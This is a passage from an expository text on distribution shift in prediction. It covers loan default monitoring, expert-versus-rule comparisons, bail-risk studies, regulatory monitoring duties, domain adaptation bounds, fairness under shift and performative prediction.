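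Making 1,221 loans takes six months, and the lender learns the last of their outcomes a year later, so the alarm comes about 18 months after the change. By then the lender has made about 3,600 loans at the higher default rate, with about 72 more defaults than it expected. At £5,000 each, the extra defaults cost £360,000. The table gives the delay for other rises in the default rate.

| Default rate rises from 8% to | Loans needed | Months until the alarm |
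|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4,721 | 36 |
| 10% | 1,221 | 18 |
| 12% | 324 | 14 |
| 16% | 90 | 12 |

With more loans, a lender could detect a small rise in defaults sooner, but even a lender with a million customers must wait twelve months for the final outcomes. It can get an earlier warning by tracking a sign such as a missed first payment, if the usual relation between that sign and default still holds.

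These figures are for a single test. A lender that runs a fresh test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Allowing each test a twelfth of 5% keeps the yearly chance at or below 5%, by the union bound, but the lender then needs about 2,340 loans for the same power, and the alarm takes nearly two years. The formula also assumes that borrowers default independently. If loans in the same year have a correlation of 0.01, as in the earlier example of borrowers who share an economy, the default rate moves up and down by about 2.7 percentage points from year to year. A two-point rise is then ordinary, and no number of loans from one year can show that the rule itself has decayed.

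Tests on the applicants' files are much faster because they need no outcomes. If the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 11% to 17%, the same formula requires only 192 applications to detect it. But the change in the files may not matter, and such a test cannot detect concept shift. With enough data it also flags trivial changes, so a platform with a million cases would find a rise from 11.0% to 11.1% statistically significant.

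Several methods are meant to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases before their outcomes are known. One finds a confidence threshold on labelled cases and takes the share of new cases above it as the predicted accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images, such as those with added noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as a new camera location or a different period. The datasets contain images and text, not loan files, so the result is only indirect evidence about lending, but it gives the lender little reason to rely on these estimates instead of waiting for real outcomes.

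### Refitting the rule

When a rule's performance declines, the operator fits a new one to recent cases, checks that it beats the old one on even newer cases, and switches. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that technology companies retrain constantly because predictions become less accurate over time, whereas medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. The practitioner can fairly blame the failures of such scores on a lack of retraining.

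How far back the new data should reach depends on how fast the population changes. Suppose a fixed rule's error rises by one percentage point a year, and outcomes arrive a year late. The latest twelve months of completed records contain 2,400 loans with an average age of 18 months, so they understate the current error by 1.5 points, and the bound for a single rule adds 2.8 points of sampling uncertainty, for a total of 4.3. Three years of records reduce the sampling uncertainty to 1.6 points but understate the error by 2.5, for a similar total of 4.1. If the error rises by two points a year, the totals are 5.8 and 6.6, and the lender should use the shorter window. The lender can choose well only if it knows roughly how fast its population changes, which it must infer from past data. If applicants react to each new scorecard, repeated retraining may or may not converge on a stable rule.

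### Beating the person it replaces

An operator who finds that a rule has decayed should drop it only if something better is available. The alternative is often an expert's judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of experts and statistical rules when both had the same information and the question had only a few possible answers. He concluded that the rules were seldom worse and often much better.

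One of his earliest cases, which Recht retells, came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess. In the 1920s Burgess used 21 factors, including age, type of offence and work history, to score men who appeared before the Illinois Parole Board, giving one point for each favourable factor. He then compared his scores for 1,000 men with two prison psychiatrists' judgements of the same men.

| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
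|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that such crude sums, which weight every factor equally, often predict nearly as well as rules with carefully fitted weights. If so, part of the rules' advantage may survive a change of population, because an equally weighted sum has no fitted weights to go out of date.

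Later reviews support Meehl. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons of mechanical rules with experts. By Recht's account, the rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured statistical rules and 10% favoured experts. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a test of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Researchers gave 400 online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The volunteers were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. By Grove's five-point standard this is a tie, so Meehl's claim that rules are seldom worse still stands, but a court that buys the score gets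 predictions little better than those of untrained volunteers.

Recht argues that rules win such contests almost by definition because the contests judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 8 of 100 applicants with identical files will default. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. If a rule forecasts the same probability p for everyone, its average score is 0.08(1 − p)² + 0.92p², which is lowest, at 0.0736, when p is the group's default rate of 0.08. Now suppose a loan officer forecasts 0% for half of the applicants and 16% for the other half. If her hunches are worthless, four people in each half default and her average score is worse, at 0.080. If all eight defaulters are in the half she rated at 16%, her score is 0.067 and she beats the rule.

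Meehl accepted that experts can notice things that the table omits. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken his leg. Meehl proposed counting how often the expert's exceptions prove right and ignoring them if the record is poor. If the record is good, the lender can add the officer's hunch to the file as another feature. Either way, whether to trust the expert depends on averages, an approach Recht calls "metrical determinism". Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and that experts who defer to rules for years lose their skill.

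His derivation also shows a limit of the comparison when populations change. The best forecast for each group is the default rate among the new applicants, but the rule uses the rate among the old ones. Recht notes that if the future does not resemble the past at all, neither the expert nor the rule can forecast well. In milder cases either could do better, since an officer who hears that a factory has closed may adjust within days, while the scorecard can't be updated until the defaults are recorded a year later. Past contests are strong evidence for rules where conditions were stable enough to test them, but weaker evidence about the first year after a change.

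### Bail in New York City

The best-known modern comparison concerns judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They then asked whether ranking defendants by predicted risk would have led to better decisions. This is hard to answer because the model would release some defendants whom judges jailed, and no one knows whether those defendants would have appeared in court (the selective labels problem).

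The researchers avoided part of this problem by exploiting differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 85 of every 100 and strict ones release 75. The researchers know how the lenient judges' 85 behaved after release, so they can let the model choose ten of them to jail. If fewer of the remaining 75 missed court than of the 75 whom strict judges released, the model chose better. The researchers don't need outcomes for jailed defendants, because the model chooses only among people who were released. By following the model, stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many additional detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

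A rule that re-ranks everyone would also release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers calculated a range for its effects. For the favourable end, they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same file. The pessimistic end amounts to assuming that every jailed defendant would have offended if released. Because cases were assigned to judges at random, lenient judges had released many defendants of the kind that strict judges jailed, and the outcomes of those releases are known. The rule would have reduced crime by 14.4% to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by 18.5% to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

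Some gain remains even under the harshest assumption about missing outcomes, so the result strongly supports the comparative argument. But the study re-ranked past cases without showing any judge the model's predictions, and its figures assume a court that follows the ranking exactly. A judge may also jail someone for reasons other than the risk of missing court, and that decision may be right by her own standard even if it counts as a mistake under the model's measure.

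### Monitoring duties in law

European and American regulators have adopted much of this approach. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep it consistent throughout the system's life, and state it in the instructions for use. They must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into its later inputs. The Act sets no general error rate, and its duty on feedback loops may not cover a scorecard that a lender freezes and refits by hand each year. These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for credit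 scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for retraining in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a company could refit a model on new scans if the result passes the tests specified in the plan. The plan makes the practitioner's routine a commitment that the FDA can check, but it covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw.

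### When people act on the predictions

A silent trial keeps predictions from decision-makers, so it cannot show how they will respond to them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant goes on to offend. A silent trial of the same tool would have recorded accurate scores but missed this effect. A lender's silent trial has the same gap, because applicants cannot adapt to a scorecard that nobody uses. It also yields outcomes only for people whom the existing process accepts.

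Data from monitoring after launch do include the effects of these reactions, but they may be misinterpreted. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records show 30 deteriorations among 100 alerts, so the share of correct alerts appears to have halved, although the model is as good as before. If the hospital refits the model on these records without allowing for the treatment, the new version will estimate the risk for such patients at 30%. With an alert threshold of 40%, it will no longer flag them. Doctors will no longer give them early treatment, and 60 of the next 100 such patients will deteriorate.

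Monitoring can also overstate a model's accuracy. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. During the silent trials, surgeons made that choice without seeing the predictions. Once surgeons see and trust the predictions, they may operate more often on the children the model flags, which would raise its measured accuracy whether or not those kidneys were obstructed. Selective labels remain a problem, because a lender cannot monitor repayment by applicants it refuses.

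Testing, monitoring and retraining are therefore most reliable where outcomes are known quickly, are known for every case, and do not depend on the decision. A model that sorts biopsy slides nearly meets these conditions if a pathologist later examines every slide without seeing the model's answer. Lending, bail and treatment decisions fall much further short. An operator in those fields can keep some of its monitoring accurate by withholding the prediction in a small random share of cases and comparing the results. But this is an experiment on the people in those cases, and if a hospital's alerts work, some patients will go without one that would have helped them.

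## The view that a bounded shift leaves a usable guarantee

A lender whose next applicants will differ only a little from its last ones can still use the classical bound. It keeps the allowance for sampling error and adds a second allowance for the distance between the source (the population that supplied its records) and the target (the population it will judge). This gives the lender a guarantee before it makes any loans, whereas monitoring reveals a bad rule only after the rule has done some harm. The guarantee depends on a limit on the shift, and some of the researchers who developed these bounds also proved how little anyone can guarantee without one.

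### The simplest case

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q, written TV(p, q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the risk of every rule changes by at most this distance:

|R_q(h) − R_p(h)| ≤ TV(p, q).

This proof assumes finitely many kinds of case z, where z includes both the file and the outcome. The rise in risk is the sum of ℓ(z)·(q(z) − p(z)) over all z, where ℓ(z) is the loss. Dropping the terms in which q(z) is smaller than p(z) cannot lower the sum, and neither can replacing the remaining losses by 1. The result is q(B) − p(B), where B is the set of cases that are more common in the target, and by definition this is at most TV(p, q). Exchanging p and q gives the same limit on a fall in risk.

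The table shows the inequality applied to the earlier scorecard that predicts default for anyone with a missed payment. That scorecard's error rate on the lender's records was 8.0%.

| | Distance from the records | Highest error the inequality allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 6.0 points | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Label shift | 10.0 points | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Concept shift | 5.4 points | 13.4% | 13.4% |

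The concept shift leaves no slack in the bound because every additional default comes from a borrower the scorecard predicted would repay. A lender that had measured the 8% on 10,000 loans would add another 1.4 percentage points for sampling error.

The distance between the populations is hard to estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that no one can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. When files are detailed, hardly any two applicants have the same file, so even two samples from a single population look completely different. Total variation also includes differences that could not cause errors for any scorecard in the lender's class. To bound how far its fitted scorecard falls short of the best one for the new applicants, a lender must count the shift twice, because the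 shift may raise the risk of the fitted scorecard and lower the risk of the best one. Tian (2024) gives a bound of this kind in lecture notes.

### A distance suited to the class of rules

Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors therefore measure only the differences that matter to a class H of rules. For each pair of rules in H, they compare how often the two disagree on source cases and on target cases. The HΔH divergence, d, is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The rule h* has the lowest sum of source error and target error in H, and λ is that sum. R_S and R_T are the source and target error rates.

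If a rule h is wrong about a new applicant, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. This gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T[h ≠ h*].

By the definition of d, the rules disagree on at most ½d more of the target than of the source, so P_T[h ≠ h*] ≤ P_S[h ≠ h*] + ½d. Whenever they disagree about an old case, one of them is wrong, so P_S[h ≠ h*] ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Putting the three inequalities together gives

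R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The lender can estimate d without waiting to see who repays. It trains a classifier to tell old files from new ones, and ½d is 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's two error rates. If that classifier mistakes 45% of old files for new and 45% of new files for old, ½d is 0.10. The classifier must sort files by whether a pair of scorecards disagrees on them, and finding the best one exactly is usually too hard.

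Estimating d from m files from each population adds another term to the guarantee, 4√((2k·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where k is the VC dimension of the class of rules. For a linear scorecard with 20 features, this term is 0.82 with 10,000 files from each population and 0.10 with a million. Few lenders could get a useful number from the theorem, but the formula shows which quantities matter.

The term λ is a more basic obstacle because it includes the error of h* on the new applicants, whose outcomes the lender doesn't have. Two possible futures with identical applicant files can have different values of λ. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the known bounds, and about two-thirds of the entries likewise contain a term that cannot be estimated.

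Defenders reply that people often have good reason to think λ is small. Users of a spam filter receive different mail but mostly agree about what counts as spam, so some single filter should work for all of them. A lender would need a similar reason to believe that one scorecard can work both before and after a recession. Even if one can, λ may be large enough to make the bound too loose to be useful. Under the covariate shift in the table, the best shared rule is the scorecard itself, with 8.0% error on the old applicants and 10.2% on the new. λ is the sum of these errors, 18.2 points, and ½d is 6.0 points. The bound is then 32.2%, against an actual error of 10.2%.

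Some methods try to reduce d by transforming the files until old and new applicants look alike, but Zhao warns that this can increase λ. If the lender deletes missed payments from every file, d falls to zero, but the best remaining rule predicts that nobody will default. Its error is 10.0% on the old applicants and 13.3% on the new, so λ rises to 23.3 points and the bound rises to 33.3%.

A few outcomes from the new population help more. A lender can fit its rule to a weighted average of the errors on both populations, with weight α on the new one. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this average differs from the error on the new population by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the unknown λ matters less as α grows. But when the new outcomes are few, a large α makes the fit rely on a small sample. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values of α did better than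 using only old data, only new data, or equal weights for every case.

### Reweighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, the lender can reweight its old records, as before, instead of adding an allowance for the shift. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, start from the fact that the target risk equals the loss multiplied by q(x, y)/p(x, y), averaged over the source. If files and outcomes are related in the same way in both populations, the outcome terms cancel and the weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which depends only on the files.

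The correction uses up data. Imagine that recent arrivals make up 5% of 10,000 old cases but 50% of the new applicants. Each of their 500 records gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 9,500 gets about 0.53. Half of the estimate now depends on 500 people. A standard approximation for the number of unweighted cases that would give the same precision is

n / E_p[w²] = 10,000 / (0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.53²) ≈ 1,900.

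The sampling error more than doubles as a result. The gap guaranteed by Hoeffding's inequality grows even more, from 0.014 to 0.14, because one weighted loss can now be as large as 10. Kouw and Loog describe sharper bounds that use the Rényi divergence, a measure of how strongly the ratio q/p varies. Raising 2 to the power of the order-2 divergence gives the E_p[w²] in the formula, which is 5.26 here. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, credits the guarantees for importance weighting to a 2010 paper he wrote with Cortes and Mansour.

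The lender must also estimate w from the files, which is hard when they contain many features, and weighting cannot make up for a kind of applicant missing from the records.

### The worst population in a ball

Distributionally robust optimisation changes how the lender chooses its rule. Instead of minimising the risk on its data, it minimises the highest risk over all populations within a chosen distance of the data:

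choose h to minimise max R_q(h) over all q with distance(q, p) ≤ ρ.

The set of permitted populations is called a ball, and ρ is its radius. One common distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between the weights q/p and 1. With this distance and a moderate radius, the worst average loss in the ball is the ordinary average plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses.

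Suppose one scorecard loses £100 per loan on average, with a standard deviation of £500, and another loses £110, with a standard deviation of £300. A lender that minimises average loss picks the first. A rise from 11% to 17% in the share of applicants with a missed payment corresponds to ρ = 0.037. In a ball of that radius, the worst average loss is £196 for the first scorecard and £168 for the second, so a robust lender, which minimises the worst average loss, picks the second. The worst average losses are equal at ρ = 0.0025, which corresponds to a rise from 11% to 12.6%. The lender's choice therefore depends on whether it expects a larger shift than that.

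The optimisation does not supply the radius. A lender can use its sample size to set the part that covers the difference between its records and the population they came from, but those records do not show how the population will change next. Zhao points out that any set of target populations that is too wide includes populations with arbitrary outcomes, so no rule does well, while a set that is too narrow may omit the shift that matters. The type of distance is also an assumption. A chi-squared ball contains only mixtures of the cases already in the data, so no radius covers a new kind of applicant. For error rates below one half, the worst error in such a ball also increases with the ordinary error, so a lender that cares only about error rates would choose the same scorecard and gain only a more cautious forecast.

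A version that doesn't need a radius minimises the risk of the worst-off group in the data. If the error is at most 12% in every group, it is at most 12% in any mixture of them, so the lender doesn't have to predict how the mixture will change. This doesn't cover groups missing from the data or changes within a group, and the error estimate for a small group may be very noisy.

### Prediction intervals

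Conformal prediction instead guarantees how often a stated range contains the outcome. In the "split" version, for example, a lender fits a model on some of its records to predict how much of a £10,000 loan a borrower will repay. It then computes the size of the model's error on 999 other records, the calibration cases, and finds that the 900th smallest error is £1,200. For each new borrower, it reports the prediction plus or minus £1,200.

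The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so with probability 90% it is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration error. If the model is poor, the intervals are wide but still contain the outcome 90% of the time. That rate is an average over borrowers and may be much lower for some of them.

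A shift in the mix of borrowers can expose that weakness. If the £1,200 range covers 52% of recent arrivals and 92% of everyone else, and recent arrivals are 5% of the source population, overall coverage is 90%. When they become half of the applicants, coverage falls to 72%. Under the total variation inequality, coverage cannot fall by more than the distance between the two populations. That distance is 45 points here, so the guaranteed coverage is only 45%.

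Weighted conformal prediction restores 90% coverage under covariate shift if the weights are correct, but the intervals are wider. The lender weights each calibration case by w(x) and finds the smallest error size for which cases with errors no larger than that hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new applicant's weight, as though that applicant's error were infinite. For an applicant with a weight of 10, a lender with fewer than about 90 calibration cases gets an unbounded interval. Zhao notes that estimating the weights from detailed files is itself a problem of learning under shift. Adaptive versions, which adjust the interval after each outcome, do not need exchangeability.

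### Two worlds with the same records

All these methods rely on some assumption that connects the new population to the old one. The earlier lender that drew a tenth of its applicants from a new region shows why. Suppose everyone in that region repays in one possible world and defaults in another. The old records and the new applicants' files are the same in both worlds, so any method that learns from them, however good, will produce the same scorecard. Each prediction for a newcomer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the scorecard's error rates on newcomers in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. With 8% error on the other applicants, as before, its overall error is at least 12.2% in one of the worlds.

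If the relation between files and outcomes can change in any way, the same argument applies to everyone. In the second world every outcome is the reverse of what it was, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 50% in both worlds.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that the more modest assumptions of covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. In both of the two worlds, the relation between file and outcome need not have changed (covariate shift), and some rule does well on both old and new applicants (small λ). But no one can tell from the records which rule that is.

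Covariate shift together with a small divergence is not enough for a guarantee either. In a version of their counterexample, credit scores run from 1 to 1,000. All past borrowers had odd scores and repaid, while all new applicants have even scores and will default. The relation between score and outcome is the same for both groups, since odd scores mean repayment and even scores mean default. If the lender uses only cut-off rules, any two rules disagree over a range of scores. Every range contains nearly the same share of each group, so the divergence is close to zero. Yet the best cut-off for the past borrowers accepts everyone and is wrong about every new applicant.

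No real credit score behaves like this, but the example shows a weakness in the covariate shift assumption. When files are so detailed that none appears in both samples, the assumption can hardly be tested unless similar files also have similar outcomes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also describes pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and greatly worsens it in the other.

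The theorems apply to learners that have no outcomes from the target population, and even a modest number of such outcomes changes the situation. Without them, an algorithm can at least refuse to answer. Zhao describes "testable learning with distribution shift", in which the learner examines the new files and either returns a rule with low risk or rejects the new sample. This replaces an assumption about the files with a test. Because the test uses only the files, it misses pure concept shift, and the lender still has to assume that the old relation between files and outcomes holds.

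### Fairness guarantees

Lenders may also have to show that they treat groups alike, and a rule that meets a fairness standard on old data may violate it on new data. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound how much worse the violation can become. One of their standards, demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates. For two groups under covariate shift, they prove that

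new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over groups of √(β(1 − β)·V),

where β is the group's old acceptance rate and V is the variance of the weights q/p within the group.

If 11% of each group has a missed payment and the lender refuses exactly those people, both groups have an acceptance rate of 89% and the gap is zero. If the share with a missed payment then rises to 17% in one group only, V is 0.037 for that group and the bound allows a gap of 6 points, which equals the actual gap. With an acceptance rate of 50%, where the bound is loosest, the same V would allow a gap of 9.6 points.

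Under label shift, each group can widen the gap in acceptance rates between groups by at most the change in its default rate times the difference between the acceptance rates of its repayers and its defaulters. The scorecard accepts 95% of repayers and 35% of defaulters, so a rise in one group's default rate from 10% to 20% can widen the gap by 6 points. A perfect scorecard would allow 10 points, because it would accept every repayer and no defaulters. Greater accuracy therefore makes equal acceptance rates more fragile. Label shift does not affect equalised odds, which requires repayers to be accepted at the same rate in every group, and likewise defaulters. A regulator's choice of standard thus partly determines which shifts can break the guarantee.

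Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million records from a US Census Bureau survey, using classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they applied classifiers from 2014 to people in the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound overestimated the change in the gap between men and women but had the right order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the covariate-shift bound on this gap was useful only for some decision thresholds. These results are encouraging, given that the data only roughly satisfied the bounds' assumptions. But the researchers had data from both populations, whereas an institution that wanted a guarantee in 2014 would have had to guess how far 2018 would differ.

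### Where the limit comes from

The case for this approach is strongest when something outside the data restricts the shift. A hospital that is replacing a scanner can image the same patients on both machines and measure the difference. A bank that plans to advertise to a known group can work out how its mix of applicants will change. In these cases, experts have a sound basis for a limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* treats an assumption as good only if a specialist in the field can judge whether it holds. It concluded that very few of the assumptions then in use met this requirement and were also precise enough to support a proof.

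Social change seldom comes with such a limit. A lender might find that default rates never moved by more than ten points in thirty years and use ten points as its radius. It would then be assuming, from only thirty annual observations, that future shifts will resemble past ones. The same kind of assumption failed for individual borrowers. A new law or a pandemic may have no precedent in the records. Kouw and Loog accept that users must in practice assume some condition, and that every adaptive method therefore fails in some setting.

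This objection rules out a guarantee for an open-ended future, but a lender can still usefully calculate how large a shift its scorecard could tolerate. If the scorecard has a measured error of 8%, with 1.4 points of sampling uncertainty, and stops being worth using at 15%, the total variation inequality allows a shift of up to 5.6 points. Economists and loan officers can debate whether a shift of that size is likely in the next year, and the lender can check incoming applications for the part of the shift that shows up in the files.

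A limit is harder to set when the scorecard causes the shift. Chen and colleagues consider applicants whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone less than m below the threshold tries to raise their score, and the chance of success falls steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a distance m below it. On average half of those who try succeed, so the acceptance rate rises by m/2. If m is 0.1 for one group and 0.02 for another, their acceptance rates rise by 5 and 1 percentage points, and rates that were equal end up 4 points apart. The size of the shift depends on what people are able to do in response to a particular threshold, so the lender needs a model of their behaviour before it can choose a radius.

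## The view that the feedback itself should be modelled

A lender whose scorecard causes part of the shift has some control over that shift, which it would not have over a recession. If it knew how applicants would respond to every possible scorecard, it could pick the one that does best on the population that the scorecard itself produces. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". People who take this view treat applicants' response as part of the problem of choosing a scorecard.

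### Stable models and optimal models

Let R(θ, D(φ)) be the risk of model θ on D(φ), the population that deploying model φ produces. The performative risk of θ is then R(θ, D(θ)), and a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk in its class. A performatively stable model θ_S meets a different condition:

θ_S minimises R(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

If a lender refits a stable scorecard to the records generated under it, the result is the same scorecard. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a lender can easily check this by collecting new records, refitting, and seeing whether the new scorecard does better on them. The lender can't check optimality this way, because records made under one scorecard don't show how people would behave under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

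For example, suppose an agency publishes a weekly probability p that a town will run short of petrol. Drivers who see a high forecast fill their tanks early, so a shortage happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The agency starts by forecasting 0, finds shortages in 20% of weeks, and changes its forecast to 0.2. Shortages then happen in 32% of weeks, so it forecasts 0.32, then 0.392, and gradually approaches 0.5. If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the performative risk of forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

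| Forecast | Weeks with a shortage | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.200 |

The forecast of 0.5 is stable, and it is calibrated because shortages happen in half of the weeks when the agency makes it. It also has the highest loss of any forecast. Forecasting 0 every week has a lower loss, even though shortages happen in a fifth of those weeks. Forecasting 1 every week has the same loss as forecasting 0 but causes four times as many shortages. Performative risk measures only how well forecasts match outcomes, so an agency that wants fewer shortages must add a penalty for them to the loss.

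Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts:

R(θ, D(θ)) = R(θ, D(φ)) + [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the risk of the new model θ on the current population, which a lender reduces by learning. The part in brackets is the change in risk from moving people to a new population, called steering. If the petrol agency switches from 0.5 to 0, its loss on current data rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but steering then lowers it by 0.30. An agency that judges forecasts only by its current data will never make that switch.

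The gap between stable and optimal depends on how strongly people respond. If the chance of a shortage were 0.3 + 0.4p, the stable forecast would still be 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, but it would now be the best available. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of 0.30. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that stable models come close to the lowest performative risk when the response is weak and the loss is strongly convex, a condition their proof of convergence also uses.

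### Why retraining settles down

The proof needs three constants. The first, L, is the sensitivity of the population to the model. Two models θ and φ produce populations that are at most L·|θ − φ| apart in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one population into the other.

The second constant, β, limits how much a change in one person's data can alter that person's influence on the fitted model. The gradient measures this influence as the rate at which the loss changes when the lender adjusts the model. If the person's data change by one unit, their gradient changes by at most β.

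The third, γ, measures how precisely the data determine the best model. The average gradient is zero at the best model, and elsewhere its size is at least γ times the distance from that model. A loss with this property for some positive γ is strongly convex.

Let G(θ) be the model the lender gets by refitting on D(θ). On the population D(φ), the average gradient at G(φ) is zero. If D(θ) replaces D(φ), the cases move by at most L·|θ − φ| on average, so the average gradient at G(φ) changes by at most Lβ·|θ − φ|. But G(θ) is the best model on D(θ), so the gradient at G(φ) must be at least γ·|G(θ) − G(φ)|. Putting the two together gives

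|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ ρ·|θ − φ|, where ρ = Lβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and after k refits the distance between the lender's model and the stable one is at most ρ^k times the starting distance. In the petrol example, L is 0.6 and both β and γ are 2, so ρ is 0.6. The forecast starts 0.5 away from its stable value of 0.5, and the first three refits reduce that distance to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108.

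This theorem gives routine retraining a justification it otherwise lacks, but convergence can be slow. Cutting the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes 10 refits if ρ is 0.6, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. A lender that waits a year for outcomes can refit only about once a year. The theorem also assumes that a given model always produces the same population, so it does not apply if a recession changes the population during those years.

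The proof assumes the lender sees the whole population D(θ) at each step, but samples are enough. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved that a model adjusted after each new case also converges if ρ is below 1. In their experiments, releasing each adjustment immediately generally worked better when feedback was weak, while collecting more data between releases worked better when it was strong.

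### Strong responses and sudden ones

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use travel times as a running example. Suppose a trip usually takes 30 minutes, and each minute that a forecast adds to this deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by s minutes. Here ρ equals s. If s is 0.5 and the first forecast is 40 minutes, the trip takes 25, and refitted forecasts of 25, 32.5 and 28.75 approach 30. If s is 1, the forecasts alternate between 40 and 20. If s is 1.2, they go from 40 to 18, 44.4 and 12.7, moving further from 30 each time. In all three cases a forecast of 30 is stable, and it is also optimal because it comes true.

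The service could make its forecasts converge by adding a penalty that pulls them towards a fixed value, because the penalty raises γ. Suppose s is 1.2 and the penalty pulls the forecast towards 20 minutes with the same weight as the data. The forecasts then converge to 26.9 minutes, but the trip takes 33.8 minutes.

Retraining can fail even when a stable model is easy to find. Anyone who knows the formula for this trip can find the stable forecast by algebra, even if s is 1.2. For models with many parameters, however, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026) that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ passes 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. Computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating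 alone, is one of the hardest problems in the class.

The proof uses a squared loss for which refitting sets the model equal to the average of the data. A model is then stable if the population responds to it with data whose average is that same model. The proof makes this average a mixture of the current model, which gets most of the weight, and the output of some complicated function T. The mixture leaves a model unchanged exactly when T does, so a fast method for finding stable models would also solve hard problems about T. Because the mixture mostly copies the current model, ρ is barely above 1.

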